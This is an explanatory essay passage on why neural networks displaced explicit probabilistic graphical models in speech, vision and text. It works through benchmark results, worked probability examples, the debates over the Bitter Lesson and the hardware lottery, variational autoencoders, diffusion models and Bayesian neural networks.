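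Researchers compared their speech recognition systems on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. The word error rate is the number of words a system inserted, missed or got wrong, divided by the number of words spoken. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports that a good hidden Markov system had an error rate of 43% in 1995. Cambridge University reduced this to 19.3% in 2000 and credited "careful engineering". Estimates for human transcribers were around 4%.

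In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft compared Gaussian mixtures with a deep network, training both on the same 309 hours of speech. On the Switchboard test from 2000, the mixtures had an error rate of 23.6% and the network 16.1%. (The 23.6% is worse than Cambridge's result because the Microsoft baseline was simpler and did not adapt to each speaker.) A Gaussian-mixture system needed about 2,000 hours of speech to reach 17.1%. The network's depth was important, and *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2013) reports 17.1% for an early version with seven hidden layers but 22.1% for a network with a single very wide layer, hardly better than the mixtures.

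Seide's team had replaced only the Gaussian mixtures and kept the hidden Markov model. As *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) explains, the chain needs the probability of a sound given a state, P(x|y), while a network trained to classify sounds estimates P(y|x). Bayes's rule converts one into the other:

P(x|y) = P(y|x) P(x) / P(y)

P(x) is the same for every state, so the engineer only has to divide the network's output by how common the state is. Suppose the network gives one state a probability of 10% and another 30%, but the first occurs in 2% of all frames and the second in 20%. The ratios are 5 and 1.5, so the sound is better evidence for the first state. This combination was more than twenty years old in 2014, but earlier researchers had lacked the computing power and data to make it competitive.

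*Updating the silent speech challenge benchmark with deep learning* (2017) reports a small experiment that isolates the effect of replacing Gaussian mixtures with a deep network. The task was to recognise speech without sound, from images of the speaker's tongue and lips. With the same input and the same kind of hidden Markov model, the Gaussian mixtures made 178 errors on 1,023 words (17.4%) and the deep network made 66 (6.45%).

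Better networks brought IBM's error rate on Switchboard to 8.0% in 2015, 6.6% in *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2016) and 5.5% in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). The 2017 paper disputed Microsoft's claim that machines had matched people. One reason for doubt was that many of the test speakers also appeared in the training data, which made the systems look better than they were. Later scores are hard to compare with these. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues corrected mistakes in the reference transcripts and changed the scoring, which lowered the record for a research system to 2.3% and put some commercial systems below 5%.

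By then, many developers had dropped the hidden Markov model as well. In 2019 Google put a speech recogniser on its phones that used a single neural network to turn sound into letters. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, to produce transcripts directly from sound, using 680,000 hours of recordings. Developers still train some of these networks by adding up the probabilities of all the ways to line up the letters with the sound, with almost the same algorithm as a hidden Markov model uses.

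### Deep networks that began as graphical models

The early deep speech systems took both their Markov chain and part of their training method from graphical models. In the mid-2000s, training a network with many layers from random weights usually gave poor results. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh found a way around this with the deep belief network, a type of graphical model.

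They built it out of restricted Boltzmann machines. Each of these has a layer of visible units v, such as the pixels of a black-and-white picture, and a layer of latent units h. Every visible unit has a link to every latent one, but no links run within a layer. The links have no arrows, and the model defines the probability of a complete state as

P(v, h) = exp(Σ bᵢvᵢ + Σ cⱼhⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼvᵢhⱼ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z directly is hopeless. With 784 pixels and 500 latent units, it is a sum over 2¹²⁸⁴ states. But once the pixels are known, the latent units are independent of each other, so inferring them is easy:

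P(hⱼ = 1 | v) = 1 / (1 + e^−(cⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼvᵢ))

A unit in an ordinary neural network performs the same calculation, a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid. Jaynes had complained that networks used the sigmoid without a reason. Here the sigmoid follows from the rules of probability, and the output is the exact probability that the latent unit is on.

To learn a weight, the program compares how often the two units are on together in the data and in the model's own samples, then changes the weight to reduce the difference. Proper samples would take far too long to draw, so Hinton had the program start from a real picture, sample the latent units, sample new pixels from those, and use the result instead. After training one machine, the program uses the values of that machine's latent units as data for the next one. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the finished stack misread 1.25% of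 the test digits, compared with about 1.5% for ordinary networks and 1.4% for support vector machines, the leading classifiers of the time. The stack could also generate new digits.

Hinton's students Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl applied deep belief networks to speech in 2009, and Seide's team also used one to set its initial weights. But engineers then adjusted all the weights by gradient descent to reduce classification errors, and made no further use of the network's probability distribution over sounds or images. They soon found that with enough labelled data and better units, they could start from random weights instead.

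Graphical models therefore competed with deep networks but also helped Hinton's group train them when this was hardest to do. This help is weaker evidence for the hope that intelligence would be built on explicit probability, because the networks worked just as well once engineers left the graphical model out.

### ImageNet

The best-known victory of deep learning came in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which each team trained a program on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The program could give five labels for each test picture and made an error only if all five were wrong. A network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton in Toronto had an error rate of 15.3%, and the runner-up had 26.2%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 16.4% for the winner, which excludes two additional networks that the team had first trained on a larger set of ImageNet pictures.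 Later winners, all neural networks, reduced the error rate to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person.

The system that lost to the Toronto network in 2012 used hand-designed image features, not a Bayesian network. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a history of the contest, describes the runner-up, a team called ISI. In systems of this kind, people chose in advance what to measure in a picture, such as the directions in which brightness changes around a point. A formula condensed the measurements into a long list of numbers, and a linear classifier learned which lists went with which category. The Toronto network had 60 million weights and learned its own features from the raw colours of the pixels.

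One of ISI's features, the Fisher vector, did involve some probability. It starts from a mixture of Gaussians, or bell curves, that describes typical measurements, and records how a new picture's measurements would shift those curves. But the mixture only summarises measurements. The team didn't model how objects give rise to pictures and then use that model to infer the objects. The winners in 2010 and 2011 had also used hand-designed features and linear classifiers, so graphical models were not leading image classification before deep learning arrived.

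Graphical models were closer to the lead in locating objects. In the contest's localisation task, ISI and a team from Oxford both used a detector by Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues, which treats an object as a set of parts connected as if by springs. The positions of the parts are latent variables in a tree-shaped graph, although the detector is trained to separate right answers from wrong ones, not to estimate probabilities. The Toronto network had an error rate of 33.5% on this task, and Oxford's entry had 50.0%. In 2014 Ross Girshick, who had helped develop the part-based detector, published one based on a neural network. On a standard test from 2010, it had an average precision of 53.7%, compared with 33.4% for the part-based detector.

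### Outlining objects

Image segmentation, which gives every pixel a label such as "cow" or "grass", depended much more on graphical models. The usual choice was a random field, a graphical model without arrows. It assigns each possible labelling y of the whole picture a cost:

E(y) = Σ (cost of label yᵢ at pixel i) + Σ (penalty for related pixels i and j with different labels)

and makes the probability of y proportional to e^−E(y). If one pixel in a meadow looks slightly more like cow than grass, the penalties from its neighbours outweigh this and the program labels it grass. In 2011 Philipp Krähenbühl and Vladlen Koltun found a variational method that could link every pixel to every other one and still finish in a fraction of a second.

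DeepLab, a series of systems by Liang-Chieh Chen and colleagues, first used a random field and later dropped it. The usual score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the categories. The network in the first version, from 2014, recognised objects well but drew blurred outlines because it worked at low resolution. Adding a random field to sharpen them raised the score from 59.8% to 63.7%. As the networks drew better outlines, the random field had less to correct, and in the 2016 version it raised the score only from 76.4% to 77.7%. The 2017 version had no random field and scored 85.7% on the official test, where its predecessor had scored 79.7% with one.

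### Text

Programmers found the names of people, places and organisations in text with conditional random fields, which John Lafferty, Andrew McCallum and Fernando Pereira introduced in 2001. The model gives a score to each possible label of each word and to each pair of neighbouring labels. The probability of a sequence of labels is proportional to e raised to the sequence's total score.

Suppose the text is "Denzel Washington", and the only labels are person and place. For "Denzel", person scores 2 and place 0. For "Washington", person scores 0 and place 1. A sequence scores another 2 if both labels are the same. The totals are then 4 for person–person, 3 for person–place, 3 for place–place and 0 for place–person. The probability of a sequence is e raised to its total, divided by the sum of these powers for all four sequences, which gives 57% for person–person. Adding the 1% for place–person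 gives a 58% probability that "Washington" is a person. If "Washington" were labelled without its neighbour, that probability would be 27%.

The usual test for this task is a set of news articles from 2003. Programs are scored by F1, which combines the share of the names they report that are correct with the share of the actual names that they find. In 2005 a conditional random field from Stanford scored 86.9%. In 2016 Guillaume Lample and colleagues reached 90.9% with a neural network whose last layer was a conditional random field. That layer accounted for about 1.8 points. Google's BERT scored 92.8% in 2018 without one. BERT is a transformer, a network that computes each word's representation from all the words in the text. It chooses each label separately, but its representation of "Washington" already reflects the word "Denzel". Another network scored 93.1% that year with a conditional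 random field as its last layer, so the layer had become optional but not harmful.

Translation changed more abruptly. The older systems used the method that Google's translator had started from, known as the noisy channel, which multiplied the probabilities from a translation model and a model of English. Latent variables recorded which word or phrase translated which. Over the years, engineers turned the product of the two probabilities into a weighted sum of many scores, in line with Norvig's remark about moving away from the real Bayesian calculation. Neural translation abandons the division and estimates the probability of an English sentence e given the foreign sentence a one word at a time:

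P(e|a) = P(e₁|a) × P(e₂|e₁, a) × P(e₃|e₁, e₂, a) × …

The rules of probability always permit this, so the network does not have to treat any words as independent.

In September 2016 Google began using such a network for Chinese to English. Yonghui Wu and colleagues asked people who knew both languages to rate translations from 0 to 6:

| | Phrase-based system | Neural network | Human translator |
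|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 |

The network closed 88% of the gap between the old system and human translators for English to Spanish, and about 60% for Chinese to English. The test used isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, which are easier to translate well than whole documents. The old method also had an advantage over the first neural translators, because it could train its model of English on any English text, translated or not.

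Topic models are harder to assess because there is no agreed test for finding topics. The standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. It infers the proportion of each topic in a document, for example 70% sport and 30% money. People also used these proportions as a short description of the document for other programs, but embeddings later replaced them for this purpose. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a word or a text, so that those with similar meanings get similar lists. Google's word2vec made word embeddings popular in 2013.

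In 2011 Andrew Maas and colleagues tried to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. A classifier that used LDA's topics was wrong 32.6% of the time, and one that used plain word counts 12.2%. In 2018 a neural network by Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder, trained first on general text, reduced the error to 4.6%. But this is an unfair test of LDA, because its topics tend to reflect a film's genre rather than whether the reviewer liked it. Many people, including some who have studied the decline of graphical models, still use LDA to get an overview of a large archive.

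### Counting the papers

Conference papers give a rough measure of that decline. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, published the primary subject area that authors chose for each of its 2010 submissions. Of about 590 papers, 58 were under probabilistic models, Bayesian inference, or latent-variable and topic models, and 18 were under neural networks or deep architectures. But reviewers already favored deep architectures, accepting six of the ten papers on them, compared with about a quarter of all submissions.

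NeurIPS, the other leading conference, was called NIPS until 2018. A blog post, *Institutions co-authorship analysis on NeurIPS from 2009-2019* (2020), uses LDA to find each year's main topics. Probabilistic graphical models ranked first in 2009, 2010, 2011 and 2014, and second to Bayesian inference in 2012. From 2015 to 2019, deep learning held the top two places every year. *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025) finds almost the same turning point by another method. A language model answered 20 questions about each paper's attitude to neural networks and Bayesian methods, and a statistical model grouped the answers. Neural networks dominated the conference's early years and were out of favour from about 1999 to 2013. The Bayesian outlook prevailed from 2006 to 2015 and then lost ground to deep learning. An IEEE Signal Processing Society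 report on the 2015 meeting also describes a conference "overtaken by a disproportionate number of papers in deep learning".

Researchers' interests therefore changed about three years after the ImageNet contest. Yudkowsky published the 2008 essays when Bayesian methods were most fashionable in machine learning, so his enthusiasm for them was less unusual than his complaints about the field might suggest.

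Other studies make the decline look less simple. *Clustering and Model Selection via Penalized Likelihood for Different-sized Categorical Data Vectors* (2017) found that the share of NIPS papers on Bayesian inference rose steadily from 1987 to 2015. *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020) also lists Bayesian inference among the topics that had gained interest in machine learning. *The Top 10 Topics in Machine Learning Revisited* (2017) found that the ten main topics in about 54,000 abstracts from 2007 to 2016 included Markov random fields, Gaussian mixtures and neural networks. A shift around 2015 could still have happened, because a count that ends in 2015 or averages over ten years cannot detect it. Bayesian inference also covers more than graphical models, including work on neural networks.

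All these numbers depend heavily on how people sort and label papers. *The review process for NIPS 2016* (von Luxburg, Guyon and colleagues, 2016) lists deep learning and neural networks as a single subject area, but graphical models, variational inference, Markov chain Monte Carlo, Bayesian inference and probabilistic models as separate ones. A ranking of these areas would therefore make the probabilistic side look smaller than it was. Counts of title words are also unreliable. According to *Analysis on ICML & NIPS* (2017), the word "deep" appeared once in the titles of NIPS papers in 2006 and 43 times in 2016. That is at most 8% of the 568 papers accepted in 2016, far less than the share that used deep learning.

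Even for the most recent papers, counts for a topic can differ threefold depending on which keywords are included. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analysed 80,814 papers from five conferences between 2017 and 2025. In 2025, 1,296 papers had the label "large language models", but 3,720, or 19% of that year's total, had a keyword containing "language model". The number of papers at these conferences also grew eightfold over the period, so a topic could gain papers while its share of the total fell. Causal inference grew to at most 2.5 times its 2022 level, about as fast as the conferences themselves. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* lists the eight most frequent keywords. Four are variants of "large language model", and none refers to graphical models. The list does include "graph neural networks", but these are neural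 networks that take graphs as input, not graphical models.

The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence was the main meeting for Bayesian networks in Pearl's time. AUAI's *Accepted Papers* for 2026 includes one on making language models safe to run on small devices. But a conference can change its subjects without anyone giving up the older methods. Its reviewers look for new results, so a method that works well and no longer needs research disappears from the programme. Paper counts therefore measure what researchers found exciting, and are weak evidence of what engineers and scientists use.

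### Where graphical models are still in use

Tracking and localisation still rely on graphical models. Drones, phones and spacecraft combine noisy readings from several sensors into one estimate of their position, and the Kalman filter that Stanley used is still a standard way to do this. Robots that map an unknown building while finding their place in it often use a factor graph, a graphical model in which each measurement links the positions and landmarks it involves. Engineers know the geometry and each sensor's typical error, so most of the model does not have to be learned. Neural networks now often supply the measurements, for example by recognising a landmark in a camera image.

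Many phones also run Pearl's message passing every time they receive data. The 5G standard protects user data with low-density parity-check codes, in which small groups of bits must each contain an even number of 1s. Suppose three bits form such a group, and the noisy signal suggests that they are 1 with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 60%. The third bit should be 1 only if exactly one of the others is, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. Combining this message with the signal's own 60% by Bayes's rule gives

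0.60 × 0.26 / (0.60 × 0.26 + 0.40 × 0.74) ≈ 35%

so the receiver now thinks the bit is probably 0. Real codes have thousands of bits in overlapping groups. The graph has loops, but its designers can choose one on which the messages nearly always settle on the right answer. Nobody can choose the structure of speech or photographs in this way.

Microsoft's TrueSkill rates players of online games to match them with opponents of similar ability. It represents each player's skill as a bell curve, assumes that performance in a game varies around that skill, and passes messages through a graph of players and teams after each result. A new player's curve is wide, so the first few games change the rating a lot. The 2018 version also uses data such as how many opponents a player defeats. On past *Halo 5* matches, it predicted 68% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 52% for the original.

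Explicit models also remain common in science where data are few or unreliable. The COVID-19 studies that used Stan and Pyro are one example, and the United Nations' projections of each country's birth rate and life expectancy are another. The UN uses Bayesian models that pool data across countries, so the estimate for a country with only a few surveys draws on data from the others and has a wider range of uncertainty. Training a large neural network on a few hundred national records would make little sense, and governments planning schools and pensions need to know how far off the projections might be.

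In some of the most successful scientific uses of deep learning, a probabilistic model prepares the input. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, first uses a program based on hidden Markov models to search databases for related proteins. The neural weather model that the European forecasting centre put into operation in February 2025 starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. The centre computes this estimate by combining new observations with an earlier forecast, weighting each according to its expected error, as a Kalman filter does.

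## Why did neural networks scale where explicit probabilistic models did not?

Graphical models remained in use where engineers already knew most of the structure, such as in tracking a car or decoding a phone signal, but neural networks replaced them for speech, photographs and text. People have blamed the amount of computation inference required, hand-chosen variables, false assumptions, graphics chips, software, and the incentives of companies and researchers. These explanations overlap, but each implies that graphical models should have recovered once a particular obstacle was removed, and in a few cases researchers did remove the obstacle.

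### The cost of inference

A simple graphical model of an n-by-n picture labels each pixel as cow or grass and links each pair of neighbours. An exact algorithm can sweep across the picture one pixel at a time. The pixels it has passed affect the rest only through those on the boundary of the sweep, so it can discard the others. But it has to store a number for each of the 2ⁿ possible labellings of the boundary, which is n pixels long. For a 100-by-100 picture this is about 10³⁰ numbers, and a machine that processed 10¹⁸ a second would need about 40,000 years.

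A trained network labels the same picture in one pass of fixed length. If it has 20 layers, each holding 64 numbers per pixel, and computes each number from a 3-by-3 patch of the layer below, it needs 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 multiplications per pixel in each layer. That is about 7.4 billion in all, which a graphics chip can do in about a millisecond. Doubling the picture's width and height multiplies the network's computation by four and exact inference's by 10³⁰. A computer twice as fast would let exact inference go only from a picture of 100 by 100 pixels to one of 101 by 101.

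*Efficient Exact Inference in Planar Ising Models* (Schraudolph and Kamenetsky, 2008) describes exceptions. If there are two labels and the model always favours giving neighbours the same label, a fast method finds the single most probable labelling. The paper's own method also computes exact probabilities, but on a grid it allows only the pixels at the edge of the picture to have their own evidence, and in a photograph every pixel has some.

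The contrast is also a little unfair, because the network only labels pixels, while exact inference could answer any question about the model, such as how likely two distant pixels are to have the same label. And engineers compared networks with approximate inference, which had become fast. Krähenbühl and Koltun (2012), in *Efficient Inference in Fully Connected CRFs with Gaussian Edge Potentials*, report that on a model linking all pairs of pixels, sampling had not fully converged on one of two pictures after 36 hours, while their variational method took 0.2 seconds.

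Slow inference seems not to have been the main problem with random fields, since making it faster did not bring them back. In *Convolutional CRFs for Semantic Segmentation*, Teichmann and Cipolla (2018) argued that random fields had fallen out of favour mainly because they were slow and hard to train. They dropped the links between distant pixels and rewrote the inference for graphics chips, which cut its time from 647 milliseconds to between 7 and 34. The neural network itself took 68. When they damaged correct labels at random, the random field raised the score from 52% to 94%, but on a real network's output the best version raised it only from 71.2% to 72.4%. A random field is good at removing scattered errors, but it can do little when the network has labelled a whole dog as a cat.

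Speech recognition supports the same conclusion. Deep networks outperformed Gaussian mixtures even though exact inference on a hidden Markov chain had always required little computation.

The amount of computation required was a bigger problem in training. Fitting a random field by gradient descent requires the gradient of Z, the sum over all possible labellings. Krähenbühl and Koltun could only approximate this gradient for one group of parameters, and they chose some others by trying a range of values. Backpropagation computes the exact gradient for every weight in a neural network in a few passes.

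### Learned features and false assumptions

Krähenbühl and Koltun's random field got its evidence about each pixel from a classifier that used hand-designed measurements of colour, texture and shape. On one set of photographs this classifier scored 13%. Adding the outputs of object detectors raised the score to 22%, and a further round of training added another five points, without any change to the graph. A better description of the pixels improved the score more than the best random field did when added to Teichmann and Cipolla's network.

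Networks then also learned to do what the random field had done. *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Chen, Papandreou and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of DeepLab without a random field. Some of its filters have gaps between their weights, so that nine weights can cover a patch 13 pixels wide, and another part of the network summarises the whole image. The network therefore uses distant pixels before it chooses a label, and it learns how to use them during training.

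More data cannot correct an error caused by a false assumption. Suppose half of all emails are spam, and the words "Hong" and "Kong" always appear together and are three times as common in spam as in other mail. The odds that an email containing both is spam are 3 to 1, or 75%. A model that treats the words as independent multiplies 3 by 3 and gets odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. Training it on a million more emails would make both ratios more precise, but the result would still be 90%. A classifier trained directly to separate spam from other mail can learn weights for the two words that add up to the right answer.

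The modeller could add a link between "Hong" and "Kong", but extra links tend to make inference require more computation. Modellers therefore left out dependencies they knew to be real, and their models stopped improving when the data grew. The difficulty of inference and the false assumptions together probably explain more of the decline than either does alone. A neural network's designer can add layers without having to keep a posterior computable.

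The Amsterdam researcher Max Welling writes in ERCIM News that with plenty of labelled data, a model of how the data arise will generally classify worse than a network that goes straight from input to label. When data are scarce and the task is complex, being able to build in expert knowledge may help. This fits the one-shot results on Omniglot but fits speech recognition less well. Built-in assumptions reduce the data a model needs only if they are roughly true, and a deep network outperformed Gaussian mixtures trained on far more speech recordings.

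### Chips, software and incentives

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the long neglect of neural networks. Most of the algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a network does. Graphics processors (GPUs), built for video games, apply one instruction to many numbers at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same with two cores and four GPUs.

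Hooker's argument extends easily to graphical models, though she does not discuss them. Two runs of a Church program may take different branches and make different numbers of random choices, so a chip that performs the same operation everywhere at once is little help. Krähenbühl and Koltun's fast method relied on an irregular data structure that also does not suit GPUs, as Teichmann and Cipolla note in presenting a version that removed this obstacle. *Deep, Dense, and Low-Rank Gaussian Conditional Random Fields* (2016) had already described a random field that ran on a GPU in 0.029 seconds, but neither paper revived the method. Both are late tests of one kind of model, though, and nobody can say what graphical models would look like if chip makers had spent twenty years designing for them.

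Software also helped neural networks. With automatic differentiation, a programmer writes only the calculation of the error from the input. The software records each step, then works backwards to find the slope of the error with respect to each parameter, so researchers can try a new architecture without deriving any formulas. People who changed a graphical model often had to work out new update rules by hand. Stan and Pyro, two tools for probabilistic modelling, also use automatic differentiation. They spread among scientists but did not replace neural networks in speech or image recognition. Automatic differentiation also cannot find the slope of a sum over 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ labellings if no program can compute the sum.

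Incentives explain the persistence of deep learning better than its rise. By Hooker's figures, a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already make money. She cites two Google researchers who found that capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising objects, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. But around 2012, Bayesian methods were in fashion at NeurIPS, so researchers who took up deep networks then were going against their incentives, probably because the networks produced good results.

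### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), gives luck a much smaller role in this history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he claims that methods which can use ever more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge over 70 years. In his account, researchers add what they know about a problem, which helps for a while, but then progress stops until someone succeeds with search or learning on a larger scale. His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision.

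Sutton counts hidden Markov models among the winners. In a DARPA competition in the 1970s, they beat programs full of knowledge about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and he sees deep learning as the next step in the same direction. On this reading, graphical models lost because people still had to choose the variables and links and because exact inference gains almost nothing from a faster computer, not because they used probability.

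Sutton treats computation as one quantity that keeps getting cheaper, but Hooker argues, in effect, that it matters which kind of computation gets cheaper. Ordinary processors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, yet deep networks took off only when researchers moved them to GPUs. She also doubts that today's leading methods will stay ahead, since brains learn from far fewer examples and use far less energy.

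Rodney Brooks, whose robots Yudkowsky had criticised in 2008, answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He objected that people still put a great deal of knowledge into neural networks. They design the architectures and label the training sets. They also designed convolution, which applies the same filter everywhere in a picture, so that the network need not learn separately to recognise a cat on the left and a cat on the right. He thought that a fair comparison had to include this labour and the electricity the networks use.

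Other critics pointed out that computation was useless without the right structure. According to *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020), no amount of computation then available would let a plain layered network from the 1990s classify ImageNet. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of two to 22 months. This is strong evidence against the view that faster chips did everything, but weaker evidence against Sutton, because he asked for general methods that make good use of computation, and the transformer is one.

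Sutton's lesson also seems to hold less well where people know a lot. Clark (2019), in *Import AI 143*, reports Welling's reply that systems such as self-driving cars need built-in knowledge of physics because no data set covers every situation. Nielsen, a physicist and writer, quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who found some particle physics problems nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning until researchers built in the symmetries. Language models don't clearly support either side. Rogers (2026), in lecture slides, quotes Sutton saying in September 2025 that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

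*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) raises a milder objection to Hooker's account, which is that researchers also shape hardware, because manufacturers build for the methods people use. Neural networks benefited from GPUs by accident in the 2000s, but companies have since designed chips for them because they succeeded. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that the lottery may still be running, since chips optimised for transformers could hold back other ways of generating text.

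Both essays help explain what happened without challenging probability as a standard for reasoning. Sutton's argument does count against Yudkowsky's hope that designers would have to understand a mind's contents before building one. Sutton calls those contents hopelessly complex and wants people to build in only the methods that can discover them.

### How networks learned to do inference

Deep learning also took over some of the mathematics of graphical models, above all the variational bound. As before, x is the evidence, z stands for the latent variables, and q is the simpler distribution that replaces the true posterior P(z|x). The product rule says that P(x) = P(x, z) / P(z|x) for every z. Taking logarithms, then adding and subtracting log q(z), gives

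log P(x) = [log P(x, z) − log q(z)] + [log q(z) − log P(z|x)]

Averaging both sides over values of z drawn from q leaves the left side unchanged, because it does not contain z. The average of the second bracket cannot be negative, for the same reason that stating one's true probabilities gives the best average logarithmic score. The average of the first bracket is therefore the lower bound on log P(x). Raising this bound improves the model or brings q closer to the true posterior.

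Older variational methods had to search for a new q for every picture. In 2013 Diederik Kingma and Welling proposed training a neural network to produce it. Their variational autoencoder has two networks, which learn together:

1. The encoder receives x and returns the centre and width of a bell curve over z.
2. The program draws z by adding random noise of that width to the centre. Written this way, z still has a slope with respect to the encoder's weights.
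3. The decoder receives z and returns a distribution over x.
4. Gradient descent adjusts both networks to raise the bound, which rewards accurate reconstruction of x and penalises a q that strays far from the prior.

A small case shows that the encoder really does learn inference. Let z follow a bell curve around 0 with variance 1, and let x be z plus noise of variance 1. Bayes's rule puts the posterior for z at x/2, with variance 1/2. Suppose the encoder instead answers with centre m and variance s². Apart from constants, the bound is

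−½[(x − m)² + s²] − ½[m² + s² − log s²]

The training objective is highest when the encoder's mean is m = x/2 and its variance is s² = 1/2. Gradient descent therefore leads the encoder to the Bayesian answer, although nobody programmed Bayes's rule into it. With real pictures, the encoder only approximates the posterior, with no guaranteed accuracy.

Welling presents this as a combination of the two traditions, in which the model that generates the data can be a Bayesian network or a scientist's simulator. In his example, the causes of a brain scan include a disease, the hospital, and the size and shape of the brain. A neural network learns to infer these causes from the scan.

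Diffusion models, which many image generators use, are a longer version of the same idea. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced them in 2015, and in 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel used them to produce high-quality images. Start with a picture x₀ and add a little noise at each step:

xₜ = √(1 − β) xₜ₋₁ + √β × noise

If β is 0.02, the original picture has shrunk to about 0.00004 of its strength after 1,000 steps, and practically only noise remains. The model runs the other way, from noise to picture:

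P(x₀, …, x₁₀₀₀) = P(x₁₀₀₀) × P(x₉₉₉|x₁₀₀₀) × … × P(x₀|x₁)

This diffusion model is a chain-shaped Bayesian network. The picture is the only observed variable, and its 1,000 noisy versions are latent. A neural network supplies every factor except the first, which is a fixed noise distribution.

In an ordinary graphical model, the designer specifies how causes produce data, and inferring the causes from the data is then difficult. In a diffusion model, the designer first fixes the inference distribution q, which adds noise to the data in steps, and then trains the generative model to match it. The variational bound used for training splits into one term per step, and most of these terms amount to the squared error of the network's guess at the noise. Training is simple because the program only has to take a picture, add a random number of steps' worth of noise in one operation, and adjust the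 network to improve its guess.

Some of the most successful neural networks thus still used explicit probability, but their variables did not have the human-chosen meanings that had attracted Yudkowsky to Bayesian networks. Training determines what an autoencoder's latent variables represent, and a diffusion model's latent variables are only noisier versions of an image.

### Bayes's rule for the weights

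These models apply probability to the data, but a stricter Bayesian would also apply it to the weights. Ordinary training selects one setting of the weights, while a Bayesian neural network starts from a prior over all settings, updates it on the training data, and averages the predictions of the settings that remain plausible. This would address Jaynes's complaint that a network gives an estimate without any measure of its accuracy.

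Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that averaging a neural network's predictions over the Bayesian posterior gave worse results than ordinary training. They tested one network on small photographs and another on film reviews, sampling the weights with a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. Predictions improved greatly with a "cold posterior", which is the posterior raised to the power 1/T for a temperature T below 1. Suppose two settings of the weights are equally probable at first, and one predicts the training data twice as well. Bayes's rule gives that setting odds of 2 to 1. At T = 1/10 the odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1, as if every training example had appeared ten times.

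Counting the same evidence ten times violates Jaynes's rules, so the result looked like a serious problem for Bayesians. But when Wenzel and colleagues generated artificial data from the prior itself, the ordinary posterior did best. This suggests that the rules were sound but the assumptions about real data were wrong. In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) proposed one such error. The usual priors imply that many labels are unreliable, but the labels in standard test sets are very good, so the network should give each example more weight than the model does.

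In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues then approximated the posterior far more carefully, using 512 of Google's AI chips. For the photographs, they ran three chains of 290 steps each. Every step took 70,248 passes through the training set, for a total of about 61 million, whereas ordinary training takes perhaps a few hundred. The Bayesian average now beat both a single network and an ensemble of 50, without any cooling. The researchers traced most of the cold-posterior effect to data augmentation, which means training on flipped and shifted copies of each picture. These copies make it unclear how much evidence the network has seen.

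This restored Bayes's rule as a standard, though the method was too demanding to use in practice. But the Bayesian average was the worst method in the comparison on blurred or noisy pictures, where accounting for uncertainty should have helped most. With heavy corruption, even a single ordinary network did better. Averaging over the weights does not help if all the plausible settings make the same mistake on unfamiliar input.

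Engineers usually estimate a network's uncertainty by training several networks from different random starting points and measuring how much their predictions disagree. Izmailov and colleagues found that the predictions of such ensembles were closer to the true Bayesian predictions than those of standard variational inference. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) recommends ensembles and related shortcuts because near-exact inference is impractical for most real tasks. However, each added member increases the memory and computing an ensemble needs, as *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) points out.

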